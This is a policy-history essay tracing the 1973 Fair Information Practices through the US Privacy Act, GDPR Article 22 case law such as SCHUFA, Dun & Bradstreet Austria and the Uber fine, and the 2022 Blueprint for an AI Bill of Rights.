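# The 1973 Fair Information Practices and the Governance of Algorithms and AI

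## The five principles of 1973 and what their authors said about prediction

The Fair Information Practices are principles for organizations that keep records about people. A US government advisory committee proposed them in 1973, when agencies and companies were moving their files onto computers. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, writes that they underlie many national privacy and data protection laws and have had broad international agreement since the late 1970s. They also appear in documents about AI, such as the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. However, the committee was writing about filing systems, and how far its principles apply to algorithms depends partly on how its members thought computers might affect the people in the files.

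### The committee and its principles

Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up the committee in 1972. His department ran health, welfare and education programs and included the Social Security Administration, so it held a great deal of data about identifiable people. Ware (2000) wrote that Richardson feared government misuse of those data, and that Congress had been discussing the Social Security number as a universal identifier. Richardson asked the committee to analyze the harm that automated personal data systems might do, recommend safeguards and forms of redress, and advise on the use of Social Security numbers.

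Willis Ware, who wrote that recollection, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, and chaired the committee when it reported. Frances Grommers, a physician at the Harvard School of Public Health, had chaired it until January 1973. The members included two state legislators, a union official, the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. By their own account, most of them probably felt no great urgency at first. Testimony from more than 100 witnesses changed their minds, and in July 1973 HEW published their findings as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*.

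They proposed five principles, which in plain words are:

1. No organization may keep a system of records about people whose very existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organization uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organization from using or sharing information for a new purpose without their consent. (Privacy lawyers call this secondary use.)
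4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. Any organization that creates, keeps, uses or passes on such records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted Congress to enact these principles as a Code of Fair Information Practice, with a longer list of "safeguard requirements" under them. Some of those requirements would apply whether or not anybody complained. An organization would have to name one person responsible for each system, log every access to the data, publish a yearly notice describing the system, and punish managers who retaliated against whistleblowers. It would also have to announce a new system early enough for the public to comment.

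The principles rest on a particular idea of privacy. Earlier writers, such as the political scientist Alan Westin, had defined privacy as a person's claim to decide what others learn about them. The HEW committee thought this gave the individual too much control. Most records exist because two parties deal with each other and both need the record, so a borrower cannot reasonably expect sole control of the loan file. But the committee had also observed that organizations commonly behaved as if the file belonged to them alone. It proposed "mutuality", which means that neither side decides alone and the person has a right to take part in deciding what the record contains and who may use it for what purpose.

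Mutuality is a rule about procedure. The committee admitted that mutuality gives no basis for saying in advance which data an organization may record, or why. It also doubted that anyone could write criteria for when a data system should exist. Instead, it offered managers a list of questions, such as whether they could achieve the same purpose without collecting the data. The principles therefore prohibit secret and unreliable systems, but not any particular kind of judgment about a person.

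### How near the committee came to algorithmic decisions

None of the principles or safeguards forbids an organization to let a computer decide something about a person. The closest is a requirement to keep data accurate, complete, timely and pertinent enough "to assure accuracy and fairness in any determination" about someone's qualifications, character, rights, opportunities or benefits. The committee's commentary discusses errors in individual records, the retraining of staff, and mistakes in converting paper files to computer files. "Fairness" and "pertinence" could be read more broadly, perhaps even as barring irrelevant predictors, but an organization with flawless data and a crude decision rule would probably have met the requirement.

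The committee did, however, see the problem of prediction in a working system. An HEW agency had built a medical database covering about 14,000 people on and around an Indian reservation in the Southwest. One part of it searched the statistics for "high risk" groups that needed preventive care. The committee found the purpose humane and the tool elegant, but noticed that organizations in general had begun to sort people this way, with consequences ranging from free medical care to a refusal of insurance. It objected that a member of a group does not necessarily behave as the group does on average, and called the mistake of assuming so "statistical stereotyping".

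The HEW committee wrote that, in theory, an organization could avoid the harm by telling people it had labelled them a risk and letting them contest the label. But the committee conceded that "a lone individual could have considerable difficulty making his case", especially where the organization had a large stake in predicting how its clients would behave.

That concession matters because the safeguards contain no separate right to contest a prediction. A person would have had to use the ordinary right to contest data. A risk label in a file would likely have counted as data, since the committee's definition included test scores and anything that gives a clear basis for inferring personal characteristics. A person could disprove a wrong date of birth with a birth certificate, but a statement that someone belongs to a group with a high rate of default may be true and still mislead about that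 person. If the organization refused to change the entry, the safeguards required it only to attach the person's objection to later disclosures of the disputed data.

The committee admitted that it did not know where to draw the line on preemptive uses of personal data. It asked whether the law should stop a credit card company from using such data to head off its customers' spending sprees, or a school district from using it to try to prevent delinquency. In both examples, the people being labeled had very little say. The committee called these difficult questions and left them open. It said that organizations could often estimate what they would lose by holding back, but that one could only speculate about the long-term harm from their growing power to anticipate and control behavior.

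The most direct treatment of automated decisions is in an appendix credited to Daniel Lufkin, a staff consultant. Lufkin examined "Correctionetics", a computer system that a California institute had designed for managing prisons, with 369 items of data on each prisoner. One of its programs barred any prisoner with a record as a sexual offender from training as a television repairman. Before automation, Lufkin wrote, a training officer applying the same rule would usually have seen the rest of the file and could have made an exception. He thought that what a system may do "on the basis of even perfect data" deserved careful thought, a question that goes beyond the safeguards.

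His evidence for human judgment was mixed, though. In the designers' trial with experienced correctional officers, the officers consulted only about eight items of data per decision, and a statistical analysis showed no underlying regularities in how they decided. Such discretion leaves room for both mercy and arbitrariness. The committee did not base a recommendation on any of this.

It also excluded much of what people now call automation. Footnote 13 to the third chapter lists computers that control road and air traffic, help doctors with diagnoses, and act as "surrogates for human decision makers" in power systems, factories and high-speed rail. Such uses typically need little or no identifiable information about people, so the committee placed their risks outside its scope. As for "machine intelligence", it saw no evidence that anyone could build a computer able to take over anything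 beyond its programming, and no dramatic breakthroughs in sight.

### The National Driver Register

The committee's best worked example is the National Driver Register, which involved only matching, not prediction. The register was a federal index of drivers whose licenses a state had denied or withdrawn. Congress authorized it in 1960, and states took part voluntarily.

Suppose Missouri revokes a man's license and he applies for a new one in Illinois without mentioning it. Before the Register, Illinois would have had to ask every other state about him, so officials checked only blatantly suspicious applicants. With the Register, one query brought an answer within 24 hours. Most states then found it easier to send in all their applications on magnetic tape than to pick out the suspicious ones. The committee called this a "dragnet", meaning the screening of a whole population to find a few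 members with some characteristic.

HEW gives the daily figures:

| Stage | People per day |
|---|---|
| Possible matches from the computer | 5,000 |
| Probable matches left after manual screening | about 500 |
| True matches (about three quarters) | about 375 |
| False matches (about one quarter) | about 125 |

So about 125 people a day might have had to prove that no state had ever withdrawn their license. Officials were supposed to treat a match only as a reason to look further, but at least one state put the full burden of proof on the applicant. Manual screening removed nine tenths of the computer's matches, but a quarter of the remaining matches were still wrong. If the screeners never threw out a true match, only 7.5 percent of the computer's original matches were right.

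The committee expected its accuracy requirement to reduce harm from dragnets, but that seems doubtful for this one. Missouri's record and the Illinois application could both be correct in every detail. The error was the conclusion that they described the same man. That conclusion is an inference, meaning something a system derives from data rather than something the person supplied, and correcting the data does not necessarily correct it. Advocates of a universal identification number argued that it would make linking records far less error-prone. The committee opposed creating one because it would also make it easier to link records about anybody. GAO's *The National Driver Register* (1978), a review by Congress's auditors, still described the Register as a valuable licensing tool that needed improvement.

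### Administrative and statistical systems

The committee proposed one set of safeguards for administrative systems and another for statistical or research systems. It defined an administrative system as one that holds data to affect people directly, by making decisions about their rights, benefits, character or opportunities. A statistical or research system holds data only for studies and is not supposed to affect any individual. People would get the right to see and correct their records in administrative systems but generally not in purely statistical ones, because the committee reasoned that people have nothing useful to check in a record that has no consequences for them.

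Research subjects needed protection from having their answers used against them. In 1969 a New Jersey prosecutor looking for welfare fraud had subpoenaed the payment histories of 14 families in an income experiment, and the researchers found no legal basis for resisting, despite a contractual promise of confidentiality. The committee therefore asked Congress to protect research data from compulsory disclosure.

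Prediction crosses the boundary between statistical and administrative records when an organization takes a risk category derived from a study of many people and applies it to one person's file. The safeguards cover both kinds of records but do much less to govern the category itself, which is not part of anyone's record until someone applies it.

Agencies also used administrative records to produce statistics. One state agency compared the earnings that some welfare recipients had declared with those their employers had reported, mainly to check eligibility case by case. It also produced a statistical report of "apparent fraud" among a substantial share of recipients. The HEW committee judged that the design did not support this conclusion, and noted that few people could find this out because the agencies had not released properly documented data. It proposed requiring organizations that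 publish statistics from administrative records to let independent analysts examine the underlying data. This safeguard comes closest of all to an outside audit, and it does not depend on the people in the records noticing a problem.

### Enforcement without a regulator

The committee considered and rejected a federal agency that would register or license every automated personal data system. It argued that such systems were too many and too varied, and that licensing them would be complicated and costly and might block useful applications. It also doubted that the agency was needed or that the public would support one of that size. It did not object to regulators in particular industries, such as insurance or hospitals.

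The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already regulated the companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers, and the Federal Trade Commission was its main enforcer. The companies had to follow reasonable procedures to assure the greatest possible accuracy, reinvestigate disputed items and drop most adverse information after seven years. The HEW committee called the Act a strong precedent but wanted people to be able to inspect and copy their own files. The Act let companies read the contents out to them instead.

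The 1970 Act was ahead of the 1973 code in one respect. A lender who refused credit because of a report had to tell the applicant so and name the company that supplied it, even if the applicant hadn't asked. Under the committee's safeguards, people would learn how an organization had used their data only if they asked.

The committee relied on lawsuits for everything else. This was slightly at odds with its own finding that people often never learn that a record caused their trouble, and that few can afford to sue a well-defended organization for moral satisfaction. It tried to change the incentives with punitive damages, class actions, recovery of legal fees and criminal penalties. The code would still have been largely an individual-rights framework, which regulates mainly by giving each person rights over personal data.

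### How the principles spread

The first major result was the US Privacy Act of 1974. Ware called the 1973 report its foundation. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) partly supports this claim. It quotes the five principles in full, but it also states that the bill did not rest on any single study and cites the Watergate revelations and years of congressional hearings. The bill originally also covered private companies and state governments, under a strong regulatory body. The senators cut it back mainly to federal systems and left the rest for study. The final Act governed how federal agencies handle information about people and took effect on September 27, 1975, according to the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1975).

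The same senators were less confident than the HEW committee in rights of access and correction. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that it was not enough to pit individuals against the government with only the power to inspect their files and the right to go to court if they had the resources and the will. Their bill included a Privacy Protection Commission with subpoena power. According to Ware, the final Act created a Privacy Protection Study Commission. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* points out that the United States still has not put the principles into one general privacy law and applies them through many separate statutes.

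Two international texts developed similar ideas further. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, issued privacy guidelines with eight principles: collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability. A 2013 revision left all eight unchanged. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature Convention 108, a binding treaty on the automatic processing of personal data.

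Most of the OECD list maps easily onto the five principles of 1973, but the American report was not the only source. HEW's own appendix on foreign developments makes it hard to accept the American Law Institute's (2024) claim that the 1973 code was the first articulation of the fair information principles. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection act in 1970, with a commissioner to oversee it. Sweden's Data Law, in force from July 1973, gave people rights of access and correction. It also required a license from a Data Inspectorate for each automated system holding personal data, the arrangement the Americans had rejected. In Britain the Younger Committee had published ten safeguards in 1972. One limited collection to the minimum necessary, which the OECD guidelines and Convention 108 also do in some form but the five American principles do not. Another was to take care "in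 coding value judgments".

Such resemblances do not prove who borrowed from whom. The HEW committee had read reports from Britain, Sweden and Canada, and the Council of Europe had passed resolutions on electronic data banks in 1973 and 1974, well before the treaty. European lawmakers were also the first to take up the question that the Americans had left in an appendix. A French law of 1978 restricted decisions made by computer alone, and was a forerunner of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

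## The right not to be subject to a decision made only by a computer

Most of the protections the GDPR gives people have recognizable counterparts in the HEW committee's 1973 list. The regulation, which has applied since May 2018, makes a controller (the organization that decides why and how to process personal data) tell people what it does with their data, show them the data on request and correct mistakes. It also limits secondary use. European lawmakers took these rules from several sources, including Convention 108 and their own national statutes.

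Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The 1973 American code included no such right and left organizations free to make decisions by computer. The European rule began in France.

### From SAFARI to the 1995 Directive

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link official files on French citizens through a single identifying number. The scandal led to the data protection law of 1978. The HEW committee had opposed a universal identifier for similar reasons a year before the scandal. The French parliament also addressed a question the committee had left open, whether a computer alone should be allowed to make decisions about people.

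Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, points out that the early German data protection acts did not mention automated decisions. The French government's 1976 draft prohibited fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private organizations. Under the final French law, no court could use an automated profile to assess human behavior, even as an aid to the judge. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

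The legislators were mostly thinking about the future. According to Djeffal, they cited "crime coefficients" in the United States in their report and warned of a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They also conceded that human decisions could be fallible. So the case for the rule was that somebody should have to answer for a judgment about a person, even if people were no more accurate than machines. That concern is separate from whether the file is accurate.

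Article 3 of the same law gave people the right to learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organization used against them. The 1973 safeguards did not include a separate right of this kind.

Few countries followed at first. Convention 108, adopted in 1981, contained no such rule, and *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) counted fewer than a handful of national laws with one before the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 of the Directive required every member state to adopt one. The European Commission had first proposed a ban without exceptions. The European Parliament added exceptions and a right to challenge the "information and arguments" behind a harmful result. The final text kept exceptions but dropped that wording.

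The Commission gave two reasons for the rule. It feared that people would lose any influence over institutions that judged them solely by their "data shadow". It also feared that officials would defer to software because its results had an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". A rule about *solely* automated decisions does not address the second fear well, because an official who defers to the software is still formally involved. Bygrave's answer was that a decision is solely automated, even if an official signs it, when nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes the decision.

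The Council of Europe added a rule to the 2018 text of its modernized Convention 108. The rule protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Under that wording, hearing the person might be enough, even if a computer still makes the final decision.

### What Article 22 covers

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software requests her score from a credit agency and rejects her within seconds because the score is too low. Article 22 of the GDPR applies if there is a decision about her that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.

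The automatic refusal of an online credit application is plainly a decision, and its effect is significant enough for the right to apply, since the GDPR's preamble gives it as an example. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the loss of a welfare benefit. Most advertising does not have a significant enough effect, although Bygrave thought that charging certain website visitors higher prices might.

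Article 22 covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, so it does not apply if a loan officer reads her file and has the authority and information to overrule the score. It probably does apply if the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, because no human is then meaningfully involved.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. An agency can profile millions of people, but Article 22 applies only if a qualifying decision follows. Bygrave had noticed the same limit in Article 15 of the Directive, which restricted applying a profile to a person but did not directly restrict creating one. Other parts of the GDPR still cover profiling, including the general duties of fairness and accuracy and a right to object.

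A bank may automate the decision fully in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must provide safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

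The applicant can use these safeguards only after she has been refused, and only if she knows that she can. The person who reviews her case may apply the same criteria as the computer. Bygrave thought that under the old Directive, a successful objection obliged the organization only to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

### A prohibition or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 protects an applicant who does nothing. If it is a right she has to invoke, the bank may refuse people automatically until they object. If it is a prohibition, the bank needs one of the exceptions before it uses the system.

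Article 22 uses the word "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals, which supports reading it as a right rather than a ban. Bygrave had similarly read Article 15 of the Directive as requiring member states to let people prevent such decisions, though he added that a state could implement it as a ban.

But the article's structure makes more sense if it is a prohibition. Explicit consent would be a strange exception to a right to object, because someone who has agreed to an automated decision is not objecting to it. And if the main rule only let people demand a human decision, it would add little to the human intervention they can already demand under two of the exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition in their joint guidelines. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed this reading in December 2023 in the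 *SCHUFA* case, holding that Article 22 contains a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke.

That matters most for people who never learn that a computer rejected them. The American scheme of 1973 also served these people worst.

### Who made the decision?

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21) began with a refused loan much like the one in the example. SCHUFA is a large German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender turned down an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court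 in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores.

The Court was trying to close a gap in applicants' right to an explanation. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender to explain a score that it usually could not explain, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The American Fair Credit Reporting Act had required lenders to name the agency but gave people no right to know how scores were calculated.

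Under the judgment, whether SCHUFA is making decisions depends on how its customers use the scores, which an agency may not know. "Draws strongly" also has no numerical threshold. A lender that weighs the score against income, savings and a conversation with the applicant may fall outside the ruling, and then the agency does too, at least for that loan.

After the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but it needed an exception for them. The judges in Wiesbaden had serious doubts that the German statute on scoring was a valid authorization, and the Court left that question for them to decide.

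### What the applicant can find out

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a controller that makes such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences for the person. The 1995 Directive already included a similar duty to disclose the logic. The best-known academic dispute about the GDPR is whether its version gives people a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them.

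In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision reached in its preamble, which is not binding, but not in Article 22's binding list of safeguards. They read the GDPR's phrases "logic involved" and "envisaged consequences" as referring to how a system works in general, which a bank could describe before considering any particular applicant.

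Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. In their view, information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the system can be separated so neatly from the individual case. An applicant who knows how a scoring model works and what data went into it can often work out why it gave her that score.

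In February 2025, the Court of Justice largely supported a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation of how the assessment worked and of its result.

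The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step meets this requirement, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. The woman who was refused a loan, for example, might learn that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. That is useful if the missed payment is an error or if she plans to apply again, but less so if she wants to argue that missed payments from ten years ago should not count at all.

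Trade secrets can limit what she receives, but the company does not decide the limit. If it claims that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court also ruled out national laws, such as an Austrian provision, that normally deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

How much a person can learn about a decision still depends on whether it was solely automated. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic involved "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer has genuinely considered the case, the applicant can still see her data, but her claim to an explanation is much weaker.

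### The Uber fine

*SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* each started with one person. In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French data protection authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the case passed to the Dutch authority. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarized the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently when low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

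The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22. It also found that Uber had violated Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about automated decision-making. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the Board, and has appealed. No court has given a final judgment on the fine.

In an earlier lawsuit by drivers, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed suspected fraud before deactivating accounts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in several of those decisions.

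If the fine is upheld, it will show that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive. But the drivers needed an organization to collect their complaints and regulators in two countries to pursue them, and the decision came years after the deactivations. The fine also does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. On February 5, 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the British version. A company may now make significant decisions by computer alone on most of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to justify the decision by contract, statute or explicit consent. Tighter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

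A British bank must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and they let ministers specify further what that phrase covers. This definition is clearer than the old text, but the protection now applies mostly after the decision is made and depends on people exercising their rights.

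The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Article 22 currently opens with a right. The amended article would instead open by stating that significant decisions *may* be based solely on automated processing, but only under the three existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Logically, "only if" and "not unless" permit the same decisions, but courts might read a provision that opens with permission more broadly.

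The change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. Under the proposal, a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This would remove the argument, available today, that a bank did not need to automate a loan decision because a loan officer could have made it.

Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the rewording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. In April the Council's Presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, proposed another compromise. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that this text preserves both the prohibition with limited exemptions and the article's "rights-based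 nature". However, the Presidency kept the Commission's point about contracts in the preamble. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made only by a computer, but its preamble adds that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have made. A bank would therefore gain much of what the Commission had offered it.

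The member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on October 21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the text went through further compromises that month. The spring drafts are therefore a guide to what the governments will defend on Article 22, but their wording may differ from the mandate's.

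The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. In June, a joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, Article 22 applies in the EU as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

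## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and other AI principles

The United States has no general law like Article 22. In October 2022 the White House published principles that cover some of the same ground, but nobody could enforce them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes five protections that people should have whenever an automated system could meaningfully affect their rights, their opportunities or their access to essential services:

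1. Systems should be safe and effective. Developers should consult the people affected, test a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and be prepared to withdraw it.
2. Algorithms should not discriminate. Organizations should check for unjustified differences in how a system treats people by race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic.
3. Data should stay private. Organizations should collect only what the context strictly requires, seek permission where they can, and restrict the use of sensitive data and of inferences drawn from them.
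4. People should get notice and an explanation. They should know that a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome.
5. People should have a human alternative. Where appropriate, they should be able to opt out of the system, and they should be able to reach a person who can fix a problem.

Unlike Article 22, these protections apply even when a computer did not make the decision alone. People should get an explanation even if the system was one input among several. The definition of an automated system covers any computation that makes or aids a decision, so a simple matching system like the National Driver Register would count.

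The Blueprint created no rights. Its disclaimer states that it is non-binding and is not US government policy, and that giving notice may be inappropriate in law enforcement. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* reported that officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, with the housing department, for example, investigating discrimination in housing prices.

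### What the Blueprint took from 1973

The White House office wrote that its principles "find kinship" with the Fair Information Practice Principles, and it cited the 1973 report by name. It said it had included the elements most relevant to automated systems, without adopting any one version of the list or limiting itself to privacy.

The influence is documented, but the office did not say which elements it meant, so the matches in the table below are only resemblances. The table also covers the non-binding OECD AI Principles of 2019, revised in 2024. The United States adopted these principles, and the office called the Blueprint fully consistent with them.

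| 1973 principle | Nearest counterpart in the Blueprint | Nearest counterpart in the OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| No secret record systems | Notice that a system is in use and who is responsible for it | Making people aware that they are dealing with AI |
| Finding out what a record contains and how an organization uses it | An explanation of the outcome; access to one's data | Plain information, where feasible, on the data, factors and logic behind an output |
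| No new use without consent | Permission for collection and use; protection from harmful reuse of data | Only a general commitment to privacy and data protection |
| Correcting a record | Correcting data; appealing an outcome | Information that helps people challenge an output |
| Reliable data and precautions against misuse | Protection from inappropriate or irrelevant data | Robustness, security and traceable datasets |

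Of the Blueprint's principles, notice most closely matches the 1973 practices. Like the HEW committee, which opposed secret files about people, the White House office opposed using secret systems to make decisions about them. Both also wanted organizations to name whoever was responsible for these systems.

The principle of correction changed more. The Blueprint's statement of principles does not mention correcting data, although its technical companion says that people should be able to see their data and correct them if necessary. The Blueprint emphasizes contesting the outcome instead. This helps with the problem that the HEW committee noticed but did not solve, because a person can appeal a bad prediction even when every item in the file is true.

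Consent is somewhat less important in the Blueprint than in the 1973 code, which required it for any secondary use of personal information. The Blueprint accepts consent as a justification only where people can give it "appropriately and meaningfully", and calls for privacy to be built into systems by default.

Protection from discrimination, testing before deployment, and opting out in favor of a human are three of the Blueprint's main protections, but none has a counterpart in the five principles of 1973. The longer list of safeguards from 1973 comes a little closer, because it included "fairness" in decisions about people and public comment on new systems, but it included no testing of whether a system worked or whom it disadvantaged.

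*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the Blueprint to about a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers, journalists and officials. Sorelle Friedler also helped write the Blueprint. In 2014 a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for "big data", and academics held their first meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of a tool that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Calls for algorithmic impact assessments soon followed. On this account, the Blueprint is at least as much a civil rights document as a privacy document.

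The Blueprint's human alternative looks more like the French rule of 1978 than anything in the 1973 American code, though this doesn't prove that the drafters copied the French rule. Unlike the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, an opt-out protects only people who use it.

### Links between 1973 and 2022

Some documents written between 1973 and the Blueprint draw more clearly on the Fair Information Practices. In 2012 the Obama administration proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles: individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. The administration presented the principles as applying the Fair Information Practices to the internet economy and printed a comparison with earlier versions. The Blueprint's limits on collecting data beyond what the context requires resemble the principles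 of respect for context and focused collection. But the 2012 list had no separate rule on automated decisions, and Congress never enacted it.

The Public Voice, a coalition organized by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, published the Universal Guidelines for AI in 2018. The twelve guidelines include a right to a human determination and a ban on governments giving citizens a general-purpose score. Another states that no institution shall "establish or maintain a secret profiling system". This clearly echoes the 1973 ban on secret record systems, but it applies to profiles, which consist largely of inferences, rather than files.

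The resemblance to the Fair Information Practices is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC at the time, had been writing about them since at least 2001. His later article "Fair AI Practices," in *Communications of the ACM*, directly compares the reports of 1973 and 2022. In both cases, evidence of harm from a new technology led to hearings, expert consultation and a government report built around five principles. Neither report created new rights, and both needed other people to act on them. Rotenberg called the similarities "striking" and thought the Blueprint could become the foundation of American AI policy, but added that it was too soon to assess.

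The comparison works better for the history of the two reports than for their content. Rotenberg prints both lists but does not match them item by item, and the Blueprint's principles on safety and discrimination would have been hard to match. He also renames some of the Blueprint's headings. For instance, "Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback" becomes "Accountability and Human decision-making", which sounds more like the OECD's principles. Rotenberg had served on the OECD's group of AI experts.

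### Counting principles

By 2022 there were many lists of AI principles, and researchers had started to count the themes in them. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center coded 36 documents by theme. All 36 addressed fairness and non-discrimination. Privacy appeared in 97 percent, transparency and explainability in 94 percent, and human control of technology in 69 percent.

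These percentages are only upper limits on support for particular rights, because a document counted toward a theme if it contained any of several narrower principles. The privacy theme included consent and correction, along with general statements that privacy matters, while human review of automated decisions came under human control. At most 35 of the 36 documents could therefore have supported a right to correct data, and at most 25 could have supported human review. The limit for access is harder to set, because a document can promise access as part of privacy or of transparency.

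The results also depend on which documents researchers choose and how they code them. A 2019 review of 84 documents by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found privacy in only 47 of them, or 56 percent. Friedler and Selbst note that the five most common principles in that review correspond roughly to the Blueprint's five. But organizations borrow principles from one another's lists, so a principle that appears in 50 lists may have only a few independent sources. A count also gives a company's one-page statement the same weight as an agreement among governments, and it does not measure compliance.

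### What became of the Blueprint

Congress passed the Privacy Act within about a year and a half of the HEW report, but it never passed a statute based on the Blueprint. The Blueprint did have some force inside the federal government for a while.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the Blueprint appeared, and public attention to AI rose sharply. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, to set minimum practices for AI affecting people's rights or safety. The order named the Blueprint as one of the sources for these practices, and OMB's memo of March 2024 repeated some of the Blueprint's sentences almost word for word. Agencies had to test such systems, assess them for discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision and maintain ways to opt out.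 They had to stop using any system that did not comply unless they had a waiver or extension.

The memo did not treat the Blueprint's data privacy principle as a separate focus. Friedler and Selbst suggest, partly from anecdotal evidence, that some officials thought the Privacy Act already did everything necessary. If so, the Privacy Act, which grew out of the 1973 principles, helped keep the Blueprint principle most similar to them out of binding guidance.

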